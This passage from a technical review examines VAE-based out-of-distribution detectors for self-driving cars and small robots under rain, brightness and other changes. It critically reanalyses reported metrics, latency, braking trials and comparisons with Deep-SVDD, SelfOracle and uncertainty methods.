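*Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision* (Das, Yuhas and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to darkness, lightness and rain. The researchers chose one latent variable in advance and added two terms to the loss, one that separates the intensity levels of a weather factor and one that puts them in increasing order along the variable. Because the levels are ordered, rain heavier than any in training should get a value beyond that of the heaviest training level, though training cannot ensure this. Labels for 25% of the training data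 were enough. On CARLA images, F1-score and precision were at least 15 points higher than with existing methods. The researchers also tested on Duckietown images and generated rain in two ways.

All these variants need someone to name the important factors before training. The detectors of Rahiminasab and colleagues check only the variables reserved for rain and the city, so fog would raise an alarm only if it shifted one of those two variables.

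## Tests in a driving simulator

A driving simulator runs the steering network, the detector and the car together, so an alarm can change what the car does next. Researchers can also make the rain heavier without changing the road or the sun, which is rarely possible with recorded drives. Ramakrishna and colleagues used the CARLA simulator in this way for the main test of their detector.

### The test drives

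The eight training scenes contained 750 images each. In these scenes, rain ranged from 0 to 50% and brightness from 0 to 40%, with the sun directly overhead. The five test scenes each lasted 20 seconds and contained 260 images.

| Test scene | Rain | Brightness | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 40%, then 60% | 0% | 2 |
| High brightness | 0% | 25%, then 60% | 2 |
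| Both | 50%, then 75% | 40%, then 60% | 2 |
| New road | 0% | 0% | 7 |

The changes came after two seconds, so each unfamiliar scene had 26 familiar images followed by 234 unfamiliar ones. The new levels were not extreme; rain of 60%, for example, is only slightly above the training maximum of 50%.

The detector used a β of 1.4 and five of its 30 latent variables. It raised no alarm in the familiar scene and one in each of the other four. Of the two reasoners, only the rain reasoner raised an alarm in heavy rain, and only the brightness reasoner did in high brightness. Both raised an alarm when both factors changed.

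The steering plots spike at the moment of the change, when DAVE-II's output went wrong before CARLA's autopilot took over. The team measured the detector's accuracy, speed and memory use, but not collisions or the car's distance from its lane, so the experiment does not show how many crashes the detector prevents.

The paper is unclear about whether the training images included road 3, the road in the familiar scene. It lists road 3 as part of the training range, but its description of the eight training scenes mentions only roads 1 and 2. If road 3 was absent from training, the detector accepted one new road and rejected another.

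### What an F1-score of 97% means here

Ramakrishna and colleagues report an F1-score of 96.98% over three scenes: the familiar one, the one with both changes, and the new road. The F1-score combines missed images and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unfamiliar images the detector flagged, FN is the number of unfamiliar images it missed, and FP is the number of familiar images it flagged.

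The detector's delay could account for nearly all of the 3% missing from the F1-score. The three scenes contain 468 unfamiliar images. The detector took 12.6 frames on average to raise an alarm, so it would miss about 25 images in the two unfamiliar scenes. With no other errors, the F1-score would be 97.2%.

The score therefore depends on how long the unfamiliar stretch lasts. If it lasted 5 seconds instead of 18, the same detector with the same delay would score about 89%. A longer stretch would raise the score towards 100%, but the warning wouldn't come any sooner.

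The team's other main figure is a minimum sensitivity of 96%. This is the lower of the detector's two recall values in the heavy-rain and high-brightness scenes. It needs care because of the swapped formulas for precision and recall, which the 2022 journal version repeats. There are two ways to read the figure:

- If 96% is true recall, the detector missed about 9 of the 234 unfamiliar images in the worse scene, which is a short delay.
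- If the team used the printed formula, 96% is precision. With about 221 correct alarms, that would mean about 9 false ones. The scene had only 26 familiar images, so the detector would have flagged about a third of them.

The quiet familiar scene makes the first reading more likely, but the published figures do not settle it.

### Which design choices mattered

The team also tested detectors that left out parts of the design procedure. Some came from searching for the best mutual information gap (MIG), and others from searching for the best value of the ordinary training objective. For three networks, the team measured accuracy with five selected latent variables and again with all the latent variables. The table gives the F1-score first and the minimum sensitivity second.

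| Latent variables, β | Search | Five selected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 1.4 | MIG, Bayesian and grid | 96.98%, 96% | not reported |
| 40, 1.5 | MIG, random | 80.75%, 35% | not reported |
| 30, 1.0 | Training objective, Bayesian | 95.83%, 63% | 85.89%, 73% |
| 30, 1.2 | Training objective, random | 94.9%, 71% | 89.73%, 53% |
| 40, 1.0 | Training objective, grid | 84.65%, 54% | 68.96%, 42% |

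An engineer without usable labels can use only the option in the last column of the table. With it, the Bayesian search gives an F1-score of 85.89% and a minimum sensitivity of 73%, well below the full method's 96.98% and 96%.

Using only five latent variables improved the F1-score by 5 to 16 percentage points in all three networks tested with and without this selection. This is good evidence that the other latent variables mostly added noise in these scenes. Minimum sensitivity rose for two of the networks but fell from 73% to 63% for the third, so the selection can make a detector less sensitive to one factor even as its overall score improves.

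The benefit of a higher β is less clear. An ordinary VAE (β = 1.0) with five latent variables had an F1-score only about one point below the winner's, but its minimum sensitivity was much lower, at 63% against 96%. The three networks with 30 latent variables all had F1-scores of about 95% or more, while the two with 40 had 81% and 85%. The number of latent variables may have affected the F1-score more than β did. However, the table gives only one result per setting, and retraining the networks might change their order.

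The training objective is also a poor criterion for choosing β. It subtracts β times the KL term, which is never negative, so a higher β can only lower the best value a network can reach. A thorough search will therefore tend to return the lowest β available. The Bayesian and grid searches both returned 1.0, the bottom of the range.

### Comparison with two other kinds of network

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their detector with two alternatives. One was a VAE with 1,024 latent variables that used reconstruction error. The other was Deep-SVDD, a network trained to map familiar images as close as possible to a fixed central point. A new image's novelty score is its distance from that point.

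The team trained a Deep-SVDD network and a reconstruction network for rain, and another of each for brightness. They tested the networks separately and in pairs, where a pair raised an alarm if either network did. A network trained for one factor mostly scored zero when only the other factor changed. The pairs detected the changes in all three weather scenes, as did the beta-VAE. The comparison does not seem to include a single Deep-SVDD or reconstruction network trained on all eight scenes, which would have been the closest comparison to the beta-VAE as a general detector.

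| Monitor | Time per image | Memory | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, five latent variables | 74 ms | 2.49 GB | 12.6 frames |
| One Deep-SVDD network | 41 ms | 3.2 GB | 11 frames |
| Two Deep-SVDD networks | 43 ms | 6.4 GB | 11.2 frames |
| One reconstruction VAE | 53 ms | 3.6 GB | 13 frames |
| Two reconstruction VAEs | 57 ms | 7.2 GB | 12.9 frames |

The beta-VAE used the least memory but took the longest. A new image arrived every 77 milliseconds, so the beta-VAE had only 3 milliseconds to spare. The team measured these times on a desktop processor, limiting the number of cores to imitate a small onboard computer.

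The slower speed is surprising because the beta-VAE does not need its decoder. The later steps, or the team's code for them, must have used up the time saved by skipping it.

The reported speedup from reading fewer latent variables is also hard to explain. The paper reports about 400 milliseconds for all 30 variables and 74.09 for five, but the encoder computes all 30 in either case, and the KL formula takes almost no time. In the earlier version of the work, Ramakrishna and colleagues reported 88 milliseconds for all 30 and the same 74.09 for nine. Most of the difference between 88 and 400 milliseconds probably comes from the software, so other engineers are unlikely to see a fivefold speedup.

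The memory advantage should grow with the number of factors. For the 38 labels in nuScenes, the team projects 136.8 GB for separate reconstruction VAEs and 10.96 GB for one beta-VAE. But the chosen beta-VAE has only 30 latent variables, so some labels would have to share one, or the network would have to be larger.

### The new road

The new-road scene tests whether the system can rule out rain and brightness as causes of the alarm. It does so in the published plot, where the general alarm goes off almost immediately and both reasoners stay below their thresholds.

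The average result over 20 runs was much weaker. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46% for the beta-VAE and about 1% for the alternatives. Because of the swapped formulas, 46% could be the share of new-road images that the system diagnosed correctly, or the share of its new-road diagnoses that were correct. Under either reading, 46% is too low to justify relying on the diagnosis to choose a response.

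The general alarm probably did not cause the low figure, because the F1-score of 97% includes this scene. If the alarm had caught only 46% of the new-road images, the F1-score over the three scenes could have been at most about 84%. More likely, the rain or brightness reasoner often raised an alarm as well, although it raised none in the published plot. That would fit the network's very low MIG.

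The alternatives scored 1% because, although they raised alarms on the new road, each alarm could only indicate a change in rain or brightness, the two factors their networks represented. The comparison shows the value of adding a general alarm to the factor-specific ones. Engineers could do the same with Deep-SVDD by training a third network on all the scenes.

### From frames to metres

The average delay of 12.6 frames lasts 0.97 seconds at 13 frames a second. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres a second, a slow walking pace, so it covered about 0.5 metres before the alarm. A car at 50 km/h would cover about 13 metres, plus another metre during the 74 milliseconds it takes to process the last image.

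The steering network remains in control throughout that distance. Half a metre of poor steering may do little harm, but 13 metres is enough for a car to leave its lane. The backup controller also needs time to correct the error or stop the car.

A faster camera would shorten the delay if the number of frames stayed the same. At 30 frames a second, 12.6 frames take 0.42 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres. But this detector takes 74 milliseconds per image, or fewer than 14 images a second, so it would have to run more than twice as fast to keep up.

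Speed also changes the detector's input. At 50 km/h, the 20-frame window covers about 21 metres of road instead of less than one metre, and successive images differ much more. The team tuned the alarm at one constant speed and notes that the window length should depend on the vehicle's speed. The alarm threshold would probably need new trials too.

### How much driving the tests covered

At the stated speed, each training scene covers about 29 metres of road, and the eight together cover about 230 metres. Each test scene covers 10 metres. The team ran the detectors 20 times on each scene, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but doesn't test them on any new streets.

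The only familiar test scene lasted 20 seconds, which is too short to show whether the detector raises a false alarm every few minutes. Even one false alarm every ten minutes would be a nuisance on a delivery robot, and a 20-second test would miss it about 97% of the time.

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, examined false alarms over more CARLA drives. They randomly split 40 familiar drives into 27 for calibration and 13 for testing, and repeated this five times. As they raised the permitted false-alarm rate, the beta-VAE detector's actual rate varied more between splits. Its false-alarm rate therefore depended on which drives were in the calibration set, even with about 2,800 calibration points.

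The weather in the main experiment also changed abruptly. Rain jumped from 40% to 60% between one frame and the next, so the p-values could fall at once and stay low. Real rain or dusk usually develops over minutes, so the images could stay too mildly unusual to raise the running total even after the steering had begun to drift. Kaur and colleagues' drives included gradual changes, and the beta-VAE detector still recognised rain but did worse than chance in fog. Ramakrishna and colleagues did not test fog, darkness or low sun, so their brightness result applies only to scenes that become too bright.

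The team ran the separate test for sudden change on similarly few drives, three of 50 seconds each. It detected no change in the familiar drive, a jump in brightness at 17.5 seconds in the second, and both the start and the end of a 20-second bright period in the third. Detection took about 11 frames. All the changes were in brightness, so these drives do not show whether the fixed KL threshold would also work for rain.

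Within these limits, the simulator shows more clearly than recorded images what triggers an alarm. If only the rain setting changes and the rain reasoner responds, the cause cannot be a different street or a busier road. The nuScenes tests could not rule out such differences.

### Emergency braking in the rain

A novelty alarm has a more direct use in emergency braking than in steering, because the alarm itself can stop the car. Cai and Koutsoukos had already tested monitors on a simulated braking system in CARLA. One network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and a second decided how hard to brake. Heavier rain could make the distance estimate wrong and cause a collision. Their monitors, a reconstruction VAE and a Deep-SVDD network, raised few false alarms and responded in less than a second.

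Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied a monitor that shares one small computer with the network it protects. Their braking system used YOLO, a network that finds vehicles and pedestrians in an image. YOLO and the monitor took turns on the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory. If either missed its deadline, the system discarded the unfinished work. A slow monitor could therefore make the car less safe by taking processing time from YOLO.

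The researchers recorded 100 clips of 500 images in a simulated city. They then drew rain over the images at ten levels, from 0 to 90%, with the method from the earlier Duckietown study. They trained both networks on images with at most 10% rain and counted anything above that as OOD. They chose this limit because YOLO's performance began to decline there. The label "unfamiliar" was therefore directly linked to failure, unlike in most of the tests on recorded images.

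The car braked if YOLO found an obstacle or if the monitor called the image unfamiliar. The researchers rated each design by its risk:

risk = 3 × P(no braking although there is an obstacle) + 1 × P(braking although there is no obstacle)

P is the share of images on which the error occurs. Missing an obstacle has three times the weight of braking needlessly because it can cause a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

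A search program then looked for the image sizes and alarm thresholds that gave the lowest risk. It could select either a beta-VAE that used only the latent variable most responsive to rain or a reconstruction VAE. The combined system's processor utilization could not exceed that of YOLO alone.

| Design | Risk | YOLO image width | Monitor image width | Processor busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO alone, 4 images a second | 0.6337 | 192 pixels | none | 93% |
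| YOLO and beta-VAE, 4 a second | 0.2104 | 160 pixels | 64 pixels | 92% |
| YOLO and beta-VAE, 3 a second | 0.2735 | 384 pixels | 16 pixels | 66% |
| YOLO and a monitor, 5 a second | no feasible design | | | |

At four images a second, adding the monitor reduced the modelled risk from 0.6337 to 0.2104. Yuhas and Easwaran report this as a reduction of 42.3%, which is the absolute difference (0.4233) written as a percentage. The relative reduction is about 67%.

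The beta-VAE gave a lower risk than the reconstruction VAE in every experiment, mainly because the reconstruction VAE missed many more deadlines. The beta-VAE would be expected to be faster because it runs only an encoder, although the timings in the steering experiment did not show this advantage.

The best design also shrank YOLO's input images from 192 to 160 pixels wide to make room for the monitor. The engineers would have missed this combination if they had tuned YOLO first and added the monitor afterwards.

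The design for three images a second had a higher risk than the one for four, even though it had more time per image and YOLO received much larger images. One possible reason is that the search did not find the best design. Another is that, in the risk model, a missed deadline can lower the risk by preventing needless braking.

### Why the modelled risk needs caution

Most of the best design's remaining risk of 0.2104 comes from needless braking. This part of the risk is the share of images on which the car brakes for no obstacle, so that share must be above 10%. At four images a second, that is a needless braking command about every 2.4 seconds on average. The commands would probably cluster when it rains, but few people would accept a car that behaved like this.

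Some of these commands follow from the rule for combining the networks. If the monitor correctly recognises heavy rain on an empty road, the car brakes, and this counts as an error in the model. Slowing down or switching to radar would be a better response to such an alarm than an emergency stop.

Under this model, a car that brakes all the time can have a lower risk than the tested designs. Such a car never misses an obstacle, so its risk equals the share of test images without one. That risk would be lower than that of YOLO alone if more than 37% of the images contained an obstacle, and lower than that of the best combined design if more than 79% did. Comparing the designs with constant braking, or with a monitor that raises alarms at random, would show how much of the improvement comes from recognising rain.

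Such a check would be especially useful for the design that ran at three images a second, because its monitor used images only 16 pixels wide. In the Duckietown tests by Yuhas and colleagues, a detector using 26-pixel colour images detected rain no better than chance. The rain levels in the two studies are not comparable, so the smaller images may have been enough here, but the low risk alone does not prove it.

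The published formulas also differ between the two systems. They count every missed deadline by YOLO alone as a missed obstacle, even on an empty road, but count a missed deadline by the combined system only if there is an obstacle. If YOLO misses 10% of its deadlines and 40% of the images are empty, this difference adds 3 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.12 to the risk of YOLO alone. If the researchers calculated their results with these formulas, the monitor's benefit is smaller than it appears.

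Heavy rain was also far more common in the simulator than on most real roads. Eight of the ten rain levels counted as OOD, so 80% of the full image collection was OOD. A monitor prevents more missed obstacles on these images than it would in a mostly dry city, where false alarms in good weather would matter more.

Yuhas and Easwaran warn that the risk figures hold only if the test images contain the same mix of unusual situations as real driving. They also acknowledge that their model treats successive images as independent. A monitor that fails to recognise rain in one image will often fail in the next, so several images a second do not provide as many separate chances to brake. The model also leaves out how braking would change later images, because the researchers recorded the clips with CARLA's autopilot driving.

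Accumulating evidence over several images, as the steering detector does, could reduce the needless braking. But at four images a second, a delay of 12.6 frames would last about 3.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 44 metres before the alarm.

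## Trials on physical robots

On a physical robot, a correct alarm can still come too late, because the robot keeps moving while the camera, steering program and detector all run on one small computer. Few researchers have let a VAE monitor stop a moving robot under these conditions. The most detailed account is the Duckiebot braking experiment in *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*.

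### The braking experiment

The Duckiebot carried a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a low-cost computer with a four-core processor, and had no separate chip for neural networks. To reduce the work of collecting images, the team first trained a beta-VAE with a β of 1.4 and 30 latent variables on 2,350 street photographs from nuScenes. They then recorded 1,240 images on the robot's own track, shuffled them, and used half to fine-tune the network and the other half as the calibration set.

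Shuffling may have made the calibration images look too familiar. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so many calibration images probably had a near-copy among the fine-tuning images. The alarm threshold could then be too low for a new drive.

The novelty score was the sum of the KL divergences of selected latent variables. The team set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for in-distribution images, and a single image above it stopped the wheels. The detector did not accumulate evidence over several images, which would have been impractical on this computer. It processed about two images a second, so the CARLA detector's average delay of 12.6 frames would have lasted almost seven seconds, longer than a typical run.

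The team made ten runs with each of four kinds of obstacle. Each run began at the same place, with an obstacle 70 cm ahead in the middle of the lane. The team called the area close to the robot the risk zone, and in their results its edge is 60 cm from the robot. Ideally, the robot would drive the first 10 cm without an alarm and then stop before reaching the obstacle.

| Where the robot ended up | Runs |
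|---|---|
| More than 60 cm from the obstacle, outside the risk zone | 2 |
| Between 20 and 60 cm from it | 13 |
| Less than 20 cm from it, without a collision | 20 |
| Collision | 5 |

The robot avoided a collision in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%), and the median stopping distance was 14.5 cm. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 74% to 95%. If the two early stops count as errors, the robot behaved as intended in 33 runs (82.5%).

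The interval also treats all 40 runs as interchangeable, although the obstacles differed. The paper does not report collisions by obstacle. If all five collisions involved the same obstacle, the robot hit it in half of the runs that used it and never hit the other three.

### Why the alarms came too late

Before each of the five collisions, the camera captured an image that scored above the threshold, but the detector did not finish processing it until after the robot had hit the obstacle.

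The detector's median processing time was about 0.54 seconds per image (the paper prints "542sec", which must mean milliseconds). In every collision, the last two checks both took longer than the median.

| Collision | Second-to-last check | Last check | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 s | 1.33 s | 2.53 s |
| 2 | 0.72 s | 0.85 s | 1.57 s |
| 3 | 0.89 s | 0.83 s | 1.72 s |
| 4 | 0.66 s | 0.62 s | 1.29 s |
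| 5 | 0.75 s | 1.07 s | 1.82 s |

When the detector finishes checking an image, it takes the newest one from the camera and drops those in between. If an obstacle becomes recognisable just after the detector has taken an image, the robot has to wait for that check to finish and then for the whole of the next one. The delay can therefore be almost twice the combined processing time. This is about 1.1 seconds at the median processing time, but it could have been 2.5 seconds in the first collision.

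The paper does not state the robot's speed, but the number of checks per run suggests roughly 13 cm a second. At that speed the robot would cover about 14 cm in 1.1 seconds and 33 cm in 2.5 seconds. Since the robot stopped less than 20 cm from the obstacle in half of the runs, an extra second of delay could easily turn a stop into a collision.

The team suspected the operating system, an ordinary version of Linux that does not guarantee when a program will get processor time. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time by comparison.

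Slow processing probably does not explain every collision. In the fourth collision, the two checks took only 0.2 seconds longer than two median checks, and the robot travels about 3 cm in that time. The obstacle had been in front of the camera since the start of the run, so the detector had also given low scores to several earlier images of it. A detector that recognised the obstacle from further away would have had enough time, even on the same computer.

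### Would the robot have stopped anyway?

A threshold at the 80th percentile flags about one familiar image in five. The detector ran 288 times in the 40 runs, or about seven times per run. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in seven checks on a clear track would be

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79

A robot could therefore stop in 79% of runs without recognising anything, not far below the reported success rate of 87.5%. All 40 runs had an obstacle, so the success rate alone cannot show whether the robot recognised obstacles or just raised frequent alarms.

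The stopping positions give some indirect evidence that the detector responded to the obstacle. A detector that flagged one in five images at random would stop the robot after five checks or fewer on average, often near the start. The actual detector averaged 7.2 checks per run. Only two runs ended in the first 10 cm, while 25 ended less than 20 cm from the obstacle or in a collision. This suggests that scores rose as the obstacle filled more of the view.

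However, the robot always drove along the same stretch of track, so an unusual background near the end could also have raised the scores. Repeating the runs without an obstacle would have tested this and measured the false alarm rate directly. The 79% figure is only a rough guide to that rate, because neighbouring images resemble each other and false alarms would tend to cluster at particular places.

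In the two early stops, the robot braked too soon, even though the detector was correct to flag the images as unfamiliar. The team had defined any image with an obstacle in the lane as OOD, including one with the obstacle 65 cm away. The KL score does not measure distance, so it can separate a distant obstacle from a near one only if the near one changes the code more.

### Moving the threshold

The team used the recorded scores and the robot's estimated speed to calculate where the robot would have stopped with other thresholds. A lower threshold moved the average stop farther from the obstacle and reduced the projected number of collisions, but caused more stops outside the risk zone. A higher threshold brought the stops closer to the obstacle, where one slow check was more likely to cause a collision.

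These projections are probably more reliable for lower thresholds than for higher ones. To simulate a lower threshold, the program only has to find an earlier image in the same run. A higher threshold would have let the robot drive past the point where it stopped, and the camera recorded no images beyond that point.

The team could not lower the threshold much without causing too many false alarms. To keep the chance of a false stop in seven independent checks to 1%, the detector could flag only about 0.14% of familiar images. That is fewer than one image in a calibration set of 620, so the team would have needed a much larger set to choose a threshold that achieves this rate. Raising the threshold that far would also delay the alarms, many of which already came late. A faster computer or a slower robot would reduce collisions without adding false alarms.

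### A novelty alarm without a network to protect

To save computing power, the team steered the robot with a conventional program instead of a learned controller. The program picks out white areas in the lower half of the image, finds straight edges in them and combines these into lane lines. It had no training data, so no image could be out-of-distribution for it. The experiment therefore does not show that the detector can protect a learned controller. The team argue that the choice of controller does not matter because the detector works independently of the steering.

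This independence makes the trial a fair test of the detector's timing. But there was no learned network for the detector to monitor, so it acted as an obstacle sensor, and a cheap distance sensor might have done that job better.

Experiments with a remote-controlled car show that the link between novelty and danger can be weak. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) trained a VAE and a collision-predicting network on images the car had recorded in one building. They then tested several stopping rules on recordings from another building. A rule could call for human help, which the researchers assumed would always prevent a crash. The table gives the share of crashes each rule averted, depending on how much of the time the car drove itself.

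| Stopping rule | Driving itself 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood score only | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Collision predictor only | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Collision predictor plus VAE likelihood score | 81.3% | 62.0% | 7.6% |
| Collision predictor using the VAE's reconstructed images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |

The likelihood score did worse than chance, since calling for help at random half the time would avert roughly half the crashes. Adding the score to the collision predictor made the predictor worse. Scores for images from the two buildings also overlapped considerably, so the score could not reliably detect the change of building.

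The result may be below chance because a plain wall or door fills much of the image just before a crash, and VAEs often give simple images high likelihoods, as the tests on photographs of house numbers showed. This score includes the reconstruction term, so the result does not apply directly to a KL detector. Still, a robot in a new building sees many harmless new things, such as a different ceiling colour, and no threshold on a pure novelty score can separate these from the dangerous ones.

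The VAE was more useful for reconstructing the images. McAllister and colleagues encoded each unfamiliar image, decoded it into something closer to the training images, and gave the result to the collision predictor. The reconstructions often changed the colour or shine of the floor but kept doors and obstacles. The improvement was small, from 85.3% to 87.5% when the car drove itself half the time, and almost disappeared when it drove itself 90% of the time.

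A milder response can also make false alarms less disruptive. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder on a physical robot that steered by camera. In familiar surroundings, the robot relied on a neural network and drove 50% faster than with a cautious baseline program. When the autoencoder flagged the scene as unfamiliar, the robot went back to the cautious behaviour and collected new training data. A false alarm therefore slowed the robot but did not stop it.

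### Making the detector faster

Much of the delay in the braking experiment probably came from sharing the processor. When Feng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the latent-space detector alone on the same model of Raspberry Pi, it took 230 milliseconds per image, less than half the median in the braking experiment. The two versions used networks with different layouts, so sharing the processor may not explain the whole difference.

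Converting the network to 8-bit integers and running it on Google's Coral chip reduced the time to 21 milliseconds. The same change slowed a detector based on reconstruction error from 347 to 492 milliseconds. The chip could not run most of the decoder's layers, so the system had to send intermediate results back to the main processor over USB.

Yuhas and colleagues worked on the same problem with two newer Duckiebots and a version of Linux modified to give urgent tasks more predictable access to the processor. Smaller input images and lower numerical precision cut the beta-VAE detector's response time by 37.5% and its accuracy by 3.5%. They also tried splitting the detector into separate programs, each passing its output to the next, but this was slower than a single program on every device.

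They also found that a detector can fall behind if the camera delivers images faster than it can process them. If the detector processes every image, a queue builds up and the results lag further and further behind the current view. The 2021 robot avoided this by dropping images.

The later paper *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* reports 56 to 90 milliseconds per image for 8-bit versions of a beta-VAE detector. A detector this fast would probably have prevented most of the five collisions. But it was timed on its own, not on a robot that was also steering and looking for obstacles.

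### The confetti demonstration

In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) tested all these tasks running together on a Duckiebot that had a Jetson Nano computer with 2 GB of memory and the modified Linux. The robot followed a lane while using a YOLO network to detect rubber ducks, which stood in for pedestrians. They dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate heavy snow. In their example images, YOLO detected the two nearest ducks on a clear track and none through the confetti.

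The confetti trial used the optical-flow detector that Feng and colleagues had developed, rather than the image-based beta-VAE of the braking experiment. A program estimates how far each part of the picture has moved horizontally and vertically between successive frames, and a VAE learns the patterns of movement that are normal on an empty track. Falling confetti produces patterns absent from the VAE's training data. Darkness or a steady glare might change the picture greatly without producing unusual movement, so success with confetti is little evidence that the detector would respond to changes in light.

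Yuhas and Easwaran report that the detector stopped the robot when confetti fell, and that the robot could reach the end of a clear track without a false alarm. The detector always responded in less than 800 milliseconds, fast enough for the robot to stop before it collided with something or left the road. The lane follower still met its deadlines.

The chosen detector took 53 milliseconds on average when run alone, compared with 800 when all three tasks were running. A timing test on an otherwise idle computer is therefore a poor predictor of speed on a working robot. The three tasks together kept the processor almost fully occupied and filled the memory, so the computer had to keep moving data in and out of storage. YOLO slowed down the most, although it had taken only 163 milliseconds per image by itself.

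A demonstration like this can show that a design works on real hardware at least some of the time, but not how often it fails. The abstract does not give the number of runs, and even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The best of the four published settings reached an F1-score of 0.97 on eight labelled videos, some with simulated snowfall. This score is probably too high, because the search program had used the same videos to choose the detector's settings. The other three settings scored 0.43, 0.54 and 0.90, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the settings chosen.

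The demonstration came closer than the braking experiment to the intended use of a novelty alarm, because the confetti interfered with a learned network. But YOLO only drew boxes on a display, and a conventional program again steered the robot. Neither trial shows a VAE monitor protecting a robot from a mistake made by the neural network controlling it.

### Real weather and light

No published trial appears to have let a VAE monitor stop or slow a physical robot in real rain, fog, dusk or glare. The team behind the braking experiment said they still wanted to test different lighting conditions, moving obstacles, corners and intersections. Their later study of compression used real changes of light, including an outdoor track, but they scored the detector on recorded images.

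A recording from a full-size car comes closest to a test at dusk or at night. For *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) collected images from a Toyota Prius driven by a human. They trained a VAE in which one latent variable predicted the steering and the others described the rest of the scene. To measure novelty, they decoded 20 random codes for each image and compared the original with the average reconstruction, giving less weight to errors in pixels that varied a lot between reconstructions.

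This score flagged more than 97% of frames from a time of day missing from the training data, and all frames with a camera malfunction. The result is encouraging for reconstruction-based detectors, and the images contained real changes in lighting. But like the other tests on recorded images, this one could not show whether an alarm would have come in time.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested an image monitor on real flights, though it was not a VAE. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a drone to imitate an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site. The monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges against fixed limits and against the values in the training images. Brightness limits could in principle catch darkness or glare with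 little computation. But the team restricted the operation to daylight and good weather, so the flights did not test the monitor in the conditions where a camera-guided aircraft would need it most.

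## Comparisons with other monitors under weather and lighting changes

Few studies test a VAE and other monitors on the same change of weather or light, and most of those that do use the VAE's reconstruction error rather than its KL score. The CARLA comparison with Deep-SVDD and reconstruction networks gives little basis for ranking the monitors, because all of them detected the changes in rain and brightness. Predicting that the robot is about to fail is a harder test for a monitor.

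### Predicting crashes from reconstruction error

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran an early test of this kind. Their monitor, SelfOracle, should give a warning before a simulated car leaves the road or hits something. They used the driving simulator Udacity and added rain, snow and a day-night cycle, none of which the steering networks had met in training. SelfOracle works as follows:

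1. The program computes each camera image's reconstruction error, using an autoencoder trained on normal driving.
2. The program fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. Sums of squared, roughly normal errors tend to have this shape.
3. The engineers choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1 in 10,000, and read the matching threshold off the fitted curve.
4. During a drive, the program follows the error over time and raises an alarm when it passes the threshold.

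The fitted curve allows very low false alarm rates with little data, whereas a conformal p-value of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration images. But the curve is reliable only if the rare, large errors follow a gamma distribution.

Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds ahead. Its VAE version did so with a false alarm rate of 11%, or predicted 55% with a rate of 5%. In normal driving, the false alarm rate was 1%. The higher rates probably come from bad weather that the car drove through safely. SelfOracle also did much better than DeepRoad, an earlier method of checking input images.

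These conditions suit a novelty detector because the strange weather also made the car fail. In one example, the error rose moderately in light rain, when the car drifted from the middle of the road. The error passed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

SelfOracle became a common baseline. *MarMot* (2023), for instance, compares against four of SelfOracle's autoencoders, including the VAE. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested SelfOracle again in the same simulator, on more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures. Some failures came from bad weather, and others from faults that the researchers had deliberately put into the steering network. Two of the three researchers had worked on SelfOracle, so this was not an independent replication.

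They compared SelfOracle with ThirdEye, which looks for unusual patterns in the steering network's attention maps, and with two ways of measuring the network's uncertainty:

- **Deep Ensembles** trains several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs vary. Five copies that steer by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees have a variance of 0.4. If they steer by −10, −4, 0, 5 and 9 degrees, it is 44.4.
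- **MC-Dropout** runs one network several times, switches off a random selection of its neurons each time, and measures the same kind of variation.

The uncertainty methods detected 6 to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Deep Ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. The best method had an F3-score of 94%. The F3-score is a version of the F1-score that gives more weight to recall. If the best method had no false alarms, this score means it caught about 93% of the failures.

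Grewal and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's weakness to the fact that it shares only training images with the steering network. A faulty steering network can turn the wrong way on a sunny road that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. An ensemble can also miss errors, because copies trained on the same images can all make the same mistake.

### Adjusting the camera in severe light

A novelty score can also help a robot take a better picture. In *Making the Flow Glow* (Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger, 2024), a camera on the wrist of a UR-5 robot arm pointed down at a cluttered table. The researchers darkened the room and pointed a strong lamp up at the camera. They then used the YOLOv4 object detector to look for eight kinds of object, including forks, cups and books.

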